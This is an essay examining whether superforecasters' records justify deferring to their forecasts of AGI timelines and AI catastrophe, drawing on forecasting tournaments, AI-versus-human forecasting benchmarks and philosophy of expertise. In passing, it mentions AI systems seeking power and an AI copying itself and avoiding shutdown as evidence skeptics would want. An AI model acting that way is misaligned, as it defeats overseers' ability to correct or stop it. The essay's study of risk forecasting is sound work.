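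Some reviewers were very careful. One AI expert noticed that "strategic awareness", part of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, could mean two things, and gave separate forecasts for each. Others made claims that are hard to defend. Another AI expert was 100% sure that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that looked attractive to use, yet put the chance of the unsafe ones causing a trillion dollars of damage at 0.001%, although nobody has a record of 100,000 comparable cases to base such a number on.

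Another AI expert's probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 0.4%, but the expert put the overall chance of catastrophe at 15%. The difference may have been deliberate. Good Judgment had asked reviewers whether their direct estimate differed from the product of the steps, because people who multiply many probabilities often get too low a number. They may forget, for example, that the later steps are more likely if the first few have happened.

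In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland also objects that the report lists what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when it could have listed what would have to go right for humanity to become safe. The first framing makes catastrophe look like a long chain of unlikely events, and the second does the same for safety. A forecaster who accepts a report's structure therefore accepts some of its author's judgement, however carefully they estimate the probabilities.

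The reviews changed Carlsmith's mind only a little, mainly because their arguments didn't persuade him. But he gives a good reason to take their numbers more seriously than their arguments. People who disagree about AI often know the same considerations but weigh them differently. This weighing is hard to explain in writing, and it may be what successful forecasters do best.

This is probably the best argument for letting forecasting skill stand in for knowledge of AI. But forecasters learned how to weigh a ceasefire announcement or a poll from quick feedback, and they have had no feedback on how to weigh 75 years of failed AI predictions against ten years of rapid progress.

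### What forecasters knew about AI

The XPT teams' written rationales show a similar mixture. Many teams included experts as well as superforecasters, so some of the weak arguments may have come from the experts.

Some of the reasoning was well informed. One team noted that earlier AI techniques had also improved quickly and then run into limits, and that a trend line can't show where the levelling off will begin. Another warned that spending on computing power for AI could not keep growing at its recent rate. A third pointed out that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly the four abilities in the "advanced AI" question, which include playing an old Atari game. The question might therefore resolve only when a much more capable system happened to have all four. That last point requires little knowledge of AI, only a close reading of the question, which tournaments reward.

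Other arguments were weaker. Some forecasters expected quantum computers to provide extra power for training AI, but progress since then has come from conventional chips. One rationale dismissed current AI research as "a dead end for AGI". Another suggested that humanity might be living in a simulation run by an AI that would prevent anyone from building AGI. Not all of these mistakes made forecasters too sceptical, since the hope for quantum computers was an argument for earlier dates. Moving poorly informed forecasters' dates earlier is therefore an unreliable correction.

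A former Metaculus employee gives a much harsher account. The employee talked to many superforecasters and professional forecasters about AI, and found that they often knew almost nothing about the arguments that it might transform the world or threaten humanity, and had no interest in them. This account is an anecdote without names or figures, and the employee had already lost faith in forecasting as a way to do good. Someone replied that the forecasters might know the arguments and disagree with them, but the employee insisted that the conversations had not been like that.

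The XPT didn't do much to fill such gaps. In a comment under Carlsmith's post, one participant wrote that people barely argued, at least in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters had not looked at the arguments in any depth. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, said he had spent so much time among people impressed by AI that he was unprepared to explain why it was not just hype. If both accounts are typical, the fact that superforecasters and experts didn't agree is poor evidence about whether a serious discussion would have led them to agree.

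### Eighty hours of arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute organised that serious discussion among 22 people in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project. Eleven participants were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts from the XPT. The other eleven were "concerned" about AI, and either worked on AI safety or were general researchers who knew the subject well. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

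The skeptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and find events that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

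Hardly anyone adopted the other group's view. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had reacted more strongly to GPT-4 than they expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which shows that even someone who accepts the species comparison can get its base rate wrong.

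At the end of the study, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side did, so ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason these skeptics gave such low probabilities. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the journal version of the study, accordingly presents it as a test of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

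There are several reasons not to generalise too far. FRI chose skeptics who had already given less than 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales for it, which may have excluded the superforecasters who were easiest to persuade. Summarising an argument is also easier than judging it. One skeptic admitted that a question about the price of computing power was "completely outside of my area of expertise".

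A very low starting probability also limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. Someone who gives 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later giving 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Measured in odds, the two medians moved by similar amounts, with the skeptics' rising by about a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. The 80 hours of arguments didn't produce agreement, but the experiment doesn't show that superforecasters were more stubborn than AI specialists.

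Both groups also thought AGI would probably come this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics expected that many tasks would still need people, or that AI would need much better physical abilities before it could do severe damage.

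Superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk therefore don't mean that they think AGI is far away. These skeptics gave very capable AI by 2100 a higher probability than the 60% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI by then, even though the two groups answered within weeks of each other. Differences in definition may also explain some of that gap.

For both groups, one of the most informative future events would be whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind by people one trusts suggests that they have seen new evidence. That is sensible, but it means the members of a group partly defer to one another. The median of fifty superforecasters who do this is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached separately by fifty people.

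The Forecasting Research Institute reports that skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and tended to spend longer on each question, and it asks whether personality affects views on AI. Most of the project's shorter-range questions resolve by 2030, and the results will help show which side better understood the near future of AI. However, Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities would do little to change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so the disagreement might continue even if one side's forecasts prove clearly better.

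### A pilot on faster AI research

A smaller study came closer to the question of timing. In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up roughly threefold before 2029 as AI took over AI research. They defined the speedup as "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

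The survey then asked people to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' was 20.5%, so most of the gap disappeared. This suggests that the groups had disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable soon, and much less about how that would affect research. Knowledge of AI ought to help most with the first question, which is about what current methods can achieve. Neither group thought that success on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would be very informative, because many people already expected it by 2027.

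But the superforecasters and experts disagreed about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median forecasts were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Even a tenfold acceleration in AI progress would not have closed the gap. Superforecasters doubted that AI could overcome physical obstacles so quickly, and expected people to intervene. However, the groups may have been imagining different situations, because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided.

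These medians could easily have been different, because they come from 18 people, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. It is odd, for instance, that such a striking advance in AI moved the experts' median by only half a percentage point. The experts also weren't typical AI researchers. All eight had experience of forecasting AI trends. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had research experience in machine learning. The comparison is therefore between superforecasters and people who combined some knowledge of AI with practice in forecasting it.

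### Between geopolitics and chess

In an online debate about deferring to superforecasters, one contributor placed forecasting questions on a range from geopolitics to chess. Questions nearer the chess end are more specialised and complex, and answering them well depends more on knowledge of the subject. Choosing a chess move involves forecasting how the game will go, but nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best move if a grandmaster were available. Similarly, a grantmaker can probably forecast what a grant will achieve better than a superforecaster who is new to the field. The contributor thought a question's place on this range explained superforecasters' strengths better than the fact that their questions resolve quickly.

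The contributor didn't know where long-range AI questions belong on this range. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, which suggests that experts can have an advantage on questions about technical progress even over 25 years. If the date of AGI depended only on how far current AI methods can go, forecasting it would probably be closer to chess than to the questions IARPA asked.

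When AGI arrives also depends on whether investors keep paying for larger data centres, whether governments restrict AI, and whether a conflict over Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips. Nardo gives examples of AI specialists predicting such matters much worse than they predicted technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected much more AI propaganda than there was, and he predicted that the internet would divide into separate ideological networks, which did not happen.

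Kokotajlo's later forecast with several colleagues, *AI 2027*, has had similar results so far. Nardo considers its technical predictions roughly on track. It also predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The concerned participants surprised by the political reaction to GPT-4 had also misjudged politics, though in their case by underestimating how much would change.

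Proposals to slow AI development are now the clearest example of how politics could affect when AGI arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Knowing how language models work is little help in predicting whether Congress will pass such a law or rival companies will keep such an agreement.

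Suppose an AI specialist gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 if nobody slows development, and a 20% chance if governments or companies slow it. With a 10% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. With a 60% chance of a slowdown, it falls to 36%. An outsider could take the first two figures from specialists and the chance of a slowdown from superforecasters, whose track record is on political questions. That makes better use of both groups than adopting either group's date.

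The two parts can't be separated completely, because governments and companies react to what AI can do. A forecaster who underestimates AI's abilities will probably also underestimate the pressure to restrict it. To judge the politics well, superforecasters would need to know how capable AI is likely to become, and on that question they would do better to start from the specialists' forecasts than from their own.

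## What AI forecasters show about the transfer of skill

AI systems now forecast short-run questions about as well as superforecasters do. Because they acquired that accuracy differently, they provide a second test of whether it carries over to questions about AI. A language model hasn't spent years competing in tournaments, and it has read far more about AI than most superforecasters have. If AI systems avoided the superforecasters' mistakes about AI, lack of knowledge would be a good explanation for those mistakes. If they made the same mistakes, the cause might be methods that work well on ordinary questions.

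### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, which FRI runs, is the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which FRI generates automatically from regularly updated statistics on topics such as share prices, the economy and armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

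The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data. AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the price is 70%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05.

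FRI converts the results to an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The superforecasters and the AI systems were therefore still closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to the actual outcome of every question would also score 68.9.

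### The July 2026 finding

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several language models and has another model turn them into a final probability.

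FRI tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the other systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests therefore did not find a statistically significant difference, but this does not establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

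AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and FRI thinks they may have an advantage there because the work is largely looking up data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on those too.

FRI cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes, and that rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no result from it by early December.

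### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment replied that FRI was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that were two years old. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The tournament results support this complaint, since working in teams made forecasters more accurate. Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions.

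Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But the superforecasters also saw prices, and some wrote about using them, including one who thought the current price of 36% was "about right".

Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so neither was merely copying, but either may have been lucky. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' lead over the market is based on only 57 resolved questions.

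Seeing the market price helps weaker systems a great deal. FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. On half of the benchmark's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd was already nearly certain of the answer. The market questions therefore measure, in large part, the ability to improve slightly on a good forecast. Someone forecasting AGI can look up other people's estimates, but nobody knows whether those estimates are any good.

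### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests that avoid the frozen baseline. A team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as the bots over the same months, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each contest. Zero would mean the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

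| Contest | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences was statistically significant. Metaculus reports that the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the spring contest's 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

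This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench, because people and bots faced the same questions at about the same time. Hatch objects, correctly, that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters, who must forecast on at least 100 questions on the company's public site to be considered. But Metaculus also selected its Pros for accuracy, and it would be surprising if the bots had caught up with them while remaining far behind superforecasters.

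The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions each season. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the Cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places.

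De Neufville works with Preseen but still compares these results to exhibition matches. The rankings change a lot from season to season. Partway through the summer, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and another Preseen bot that had done well in spring was 40th. The Cup shows that bots can compete with very good forecasters, but fifty questions are too few to show which are better.

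### Have AI forecasters made the same mistake about AI?

In November 2026, Alexander claimed that top forecasters, including AI forecasters, underestimate AI progress every year, though some of the experts he consulted think this needs no special explanation. One unexpectedly fast period can make careful forecasters' estimates too low on nearly every AI question, and if they gave such fast progress a 20% chance, it should happen one time in five.

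This defence is weaker when forecasts are too low several years in a row, because forecasters can learn from each year's surprise. If they adjust properly, their next median forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, so three low forecasts in a row would occur by luck one time in eight. That isn't very unlikely, especially as people noticed AI because forecasts of it went wrong. Someone who examined ten unrelated fields would have about a 74% chance of finding such a run in at least one.

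However, counting the years ignores the size of the errors. Forecasters gave probabilities below 10% to several AI results that occurred, including the 5% for a Millennium Prize solution. Luck could explain a run of slightly low medians much more easily than errors this large, so they probably weren't just luck, at least for the human forecasters.

There is much less evidence about AI forecasters. The Millennium Prize forecast is the only miss by AI systems that Alexander describes. For other misses, he refers readers to Todd, who scores superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, but no AI forecasting systems. AI systems were also far behind the Pros as recently as mid-2025, so any earlier mistakes about AI are weak evidence of how well a highly accurate forecaster would do on the subject. One bad forecast from systems that only recently became accurate is a reason to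 test them on many more AI questions, but it doesn't support many other conclusions.

### Why AI forecasters are not independent witnesses

Even a long list of errors shared by AI and human forecasters would be weaker evidence than it seems, because language models train on human writing, including forecasts and advice about forecasting. The systems built on them also often look up human forecasts before answering.

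Developers sometimes give AI forecasters the superforecasters' habits directly. Metaculus instructs its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. Sempere suspects that almost exactly this habit misleads people on long-range questions. None of these bots reached the top ten in spring 2026, and the makers of better ones may give different instructions. Still, a bot that follows this advice and underestimates AI has repeated a human mistake, and its forecast is little evidence of what a forecaster who became accurate in another way would predict.

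A hypothetical example shows how much independence between groups of forecasters matters. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that short-run skill carries over to AI. A group of forecasters has an 80% chance of badly underestimating AI if skill doesn't carry over, and a 30% chance if it does. One group's miss raises the probability that skill doesn't carry over from 50% to 73%. A miss by a second, independent group would raise it to 88%, but if the second group copied the first, the probability should stay at 73%. AI forecasters fall somewhere between full independence and copying.

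The shared miss casts some doubt on the idea that superforecasters' forecasts were too low because they knew little about AI. Some apparently did know little and had no interest in learning more, but a language model can summarise the technical arguments in minutes. If its forecasts are still too low, ignorance of those arguments can't be the whole problem. A model may lack recent knowledge, since most of its information predates the end of its training, although searching the news makes up for some of this.

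Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily by running the same AI system with and without the advice about the status quo and scoring both versions on a few hundred AI questions. The same test isn't possible with superforecasters, because nobody can remove one of their habits and have them repeat the forecast.

AI forecasters' results on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election, are clearer evidence that skill may not transfer. About a year before Alexander's November essay, FRI found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. So a forecaster can do very well on ordinary questions and much worse when the form of the question changes, even if the subject stays the same. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind top superforecasters.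 Many AGI forecasts are conditional, including LEAP's median dates and any estimate that assumes no slowdown.

FRI is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This lets them score forecasts about cause and effect, which is rarely possible in the real world because events happen only once. Skill at forecasting a game might not carry over to forecasting AGI either, but the game would test a skill that election questions don't.

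### What parity does to superforecasters' standing

Superforecasters' demonstrated skill is no longer rare, though its rarity is part of the usual argument for deferring to them. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, whereas a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If accuracy on short-run questions were enough to justify deference on AGI, the best AI systems would deserve nearly as much of it as superforecasters. If the two then gave different AGI dates, an outsider could not use the short-run record to choose between them.

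Agreement between AI and human forecasters would be only mildly reassuring. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three may be right, but one system explained that halving the rate would be extraordinarily difficult "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast for 2040 that sets aside the possibility of much faster AI progress partly assumes an answer to the question of when AGI will arrive.

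Alexander did not defer to the systems when he disliked their answer. He asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, which many people in his movement are working towards. The systems put it at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was too unlike those on which AI forecasters had done well, while admitting that this was "a bad look". The same exception applies to superforecasters' predictions about AGI, and anyone who invokes it should do so whether or not they like the predicted date.

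Superforecasters may still be ahead of AI in politics and economics, especially when they work together and keep updating their forecasts. They have outperformed markets on interest rates, while an AI system only matched the markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market. But the races were not 16 separate tests, and one correct judgement about the national mood could explain much of the lead, since superforecasters were more confident than the market in the winning Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Iowa alone accounted for about 40% of the lead.

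Superforecasters are themselves the domain experts on one AI question, namely when AI will outdo them at forecasting. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI beating the ForecastBench baseline was 2028, while the AI experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them bullish, because many expected the benchmark's design to favour AI. One pointed out that, with enough attempts, some system would pass by chance. But knowing how a benchmark works is part of knowing the subject, and here it led superforecasters to expect faster progress than the AI experts did. Five months later, FRI announced that AI had probably caught up.

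## How much weight a track record should carry

An outsider who adopts superforecasters' AGI dates because of their record is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Tournament organisers measured superforecasters' accuracy, and it was high.
2. The accuracy came from a general forecasting skill.
3. The skill carries over to the question of when AGI will arrive.
4. No rival group has better credentials on that question.

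The first premise is hard to dispute. Kokotajlo reports that participants in the Good Judgment Project were on the right side of a question on 75% of days on average, compared with 47% expected by chance, and that superforecasters were on the right side almost all the time. The second premise mostly holds up against suspicions that the results came from luck, elite teams or clever averaging, because ordinary participants who did well on early questions continued to do well.

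Most of the objections are to the third premise. Superforecasters earned their record by forecasting months ahead, AGI has no agreed reference class, many superforecasters know little about AI, and their forecasts of AI test scores were too low. Kokotajlo warns that even the tournament's findings about longer horizons might not hold for other kinds of question, since weather information is useful for days and climate information for decades.

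Scores from Metaculus suggest that a crowd can be accurate in general but forecast AI badly. A year before questions resolved, the site's crowd had an average Brier score of 0.145 across all subjects but 0.254 on AI, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Track records may still help with AI, because the site's own forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records, scored 0.107 on the same AI questions. However, only 46 AI questions had resolved when the scores were compiled, and only 13 of them had been open for a year.

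The fourth premise concerns how superforecasters compare with other forecasters. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred, and AI systems now forecast short-run questions about as well as superforecasters do. Even in geopolitics, there is little evidence that superforecasters beat specialists. According to the Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, in a fair comparison with intelligence analysts, the amateurs had a 10% advantage that was not statistically significant.

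Adopting the superforecasters' number requires all four premises, but giving it some weight requires only that their skill carries over in part, even if other groups deserve weight too. If the third premise fails and nobody can forecast AGI, even the best-qualified forecasters are guessing, and an outsider has more reason to remain very unsure than to settle on their date.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

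Philosophers have studied a general version of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence, and they point in different directions on AGI:

- The experts' arguments. A layperson who can't tell whether the claims are true may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. The 80-hour discussion between AI skeptics and people concerned about AI had no such winner, since each side could list the other's arguments.
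- Agreement from other experts. This favours neither group clearly, because forecasters and AI specialists both disagree among themselves.
- Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials. AI researchers have credentials in AI, while superforecasters have a title that they earned on other subjects.
- Interests and biases. Superforecasters do best here, since most have no stake in AI.
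- Track records. Goldman thinks these may be a layperson's best evidence.

Track records are useful because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Goldman's example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else understands it.

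However, Goldman means a record of answering questions in the same field. We can now check superforecasters' predictions about Syria and AI test scores, but not yet their predictions about AGI. The third premise already raises the question of whether success on Syria counts as success in the relevant field.

He also distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Experts in the strong sense have many true beliefs about the main questions in their field and can answer new ones. Experts in the weaker sense know the evidence and what other specialists think of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. AI researchers are clearly experts on AGI in the weaker sense, but perhaps nobody is an expert in the strong sense on when it will arrive.

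Goldman's treatment of agreement bears directly on panel medians. Suppose one forecaster, X, believes a hypothesis *H*, and a second forecaster, Y, agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether or not X was right, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, even if Y is exactly as reliable as X. But Y's agreement does provide some independent support if Y listens to X's reasons and looks for flaws that X missed before agreeing.

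One team suggested deferring to Ajeya Cotra's AGI estimates. Any XPT superforecasters who did so added to the evidence only when they would have noticed if the estimates were wrong.

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's criteria are sensible, but that laypeople can't apply them without expertise. To judge whether experts agree for good reasons, laypeople have to know how much specialists in that field should rely on each other. Track records are also hard for them to judge, because experts dispute which successes are relevant. During the Covid pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of lockdowns, and laypeople could not easily tell whose past successes mattered more.

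Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge matters outside their own field. Superforecasters who forecast AGI may be doing this, but so are AI researchers who forecast laws and investment. Levy argues that laypeople do something similar when they judge whether a skill transfers from one field to another.

This is a serious problem for anyone who feels sure that forecasting skill does or doesn't extend to AGI, but less of one for scored forecasts. People can see that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal that AI then won, even if they don't understand language models. They do need expertise to judge how much a gold medal reveals about AGI. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends looking at how experts reach their conclusions as well as how often they are right, partly because this helps to show how far their skill extends.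 Levy would reply that this inspection also takes expertise.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

A more radical objection is that no record could support forecasts of an event like this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: with the frequency of similar past events, a trusted model of how the event comes about, or a good forecasting record. For human extinction caused by AI, they think all three fail. They compare relying on a record here to trusting a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's skill at calling elections is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

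Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from scores whether a forecaster exaggerates very unlikely dangers. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and the expected difference in Brier score on such a question is well under 0.0001. Averaged over all questions, the difference is less than one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

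The figure of a trillion questions depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Scores can detect such errors with far fewer than a trillion questions, but nobody has 800 independent questions that resemble human extinction, so the practical conclusion still holds for extinction.

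The lack of similar past events and the long wait for an answer are both problems for forecasts of AGI dates. The problem with tiny probabilities hardly applies, since the main forecasts for 2050 are between 20% and 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. They accept that someone who has predicted earlier milestones well will probably predict later ones well, but they warn that AGI is hard to define and that definitions based on exams make it too easy to reach. By this reasoning, an outsider should give much more weight to forecasters' records on AI than to their records on elections.

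Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless write that if anyone's extinction estimates deserve weight, those of forecasting experts deserve more than those of AI experts, because research has found that domain experts forecast worse. They wrote this a year before FRI published the XPT's first accuracy results, and the research comparing superforecasters with experts is weaker than they imply.

They largely agree that a unique event can have a probability, but they deny that anyone has good grounds for a particular number, and they object only to using such numbers in public policy. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* missed this point when accusing them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability in the episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024).

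Hickman gave a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024). Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and had previously worked at FRI, points out that people who refuse to give a probability still make judgements about the future, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor do so when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Someone deciding whether to retrain for another career also has to act on some judgement of how likely AGI is in the next ten years, even if they don't put a number on it.

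Hickman's example of a useful forecast is Metaculus' estimate of whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This supports trusting crowd forecasts of politics, but it doesn't show that skill at forecasting politics transfers to AI. Hickman also argues that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others should trust them less when they call AI hype. This suggestion is more helpful because it uses forecasts about AI to judge how well people understand AI, and it can be applied before AGI arrives.

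### Larsen's four grounds for deference

In 2026 Thomas Larsen argued that people should give superforecasters' views on AI very little weight. Larsen accepts four main grounds for deferring to someone and thinks that none of them applies to superforecasters.

A track record should carry more weight when it is visibly good and in the exact field, because people who excel in one field often have wild opinions about others. Larsen considers the superforecasters' record on AI bad. He anticipated the objection that benchmarks may not reflect real effects, and said he knew of no systematic superforecasts of effects such as revenue. The LEAP revenue forecasts partly fill that gap and support his view, although forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment.

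Someone may also work in a field that selects strictly for being right. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising statement about mathematics without following the proof, because mathematicians check each other's results and those who are often wrong don't last. He would be much slower to defer to a philosopher. Another contributor guessed that between 30% and 60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time, though the first superforecasters were the top 2% of a well-educated group. However strict their tournament was, it did not select them for knowledge of AI.

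Larsen's third ground for deferring to someone is that they regularly make correct arguments. If they often change another person's mind with arguments that hold up, it makes sense for that person to trust their conclusions even when the reasoning is hard to follow. In his experience, superforecasters are smart and reasonable but don't know much about AI. He advises people in AI to talk to a superforecaster before deferring to one.

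Finally, one can defer to people because they are honest and much more intelligent than oneself. Larsen thinks the superforecaster title is no better a reason to defer to someone on these grounds than a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

One respondent in the same discussion defended superforecasters, arguing that AGI's arrival depends on technical progress, regulation and how quickly people adopt new technology, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. The respondent added that a "domain expert" is often just someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. If nobody can easily check who is right on the subject, that weakens the grounds for Larsen's confidence in his own view as well as the case for deferring to superforecasters. The respondent also called Larsen's argument partly circular, because he judges superforecasters' reasoning about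 AI by his own view of it, which they disagree with.

Larsen replied that judging arguments works this way, because anyone who defers to a person for making good arguments has to decide which arguments are good. He agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs, but only on the third ground.

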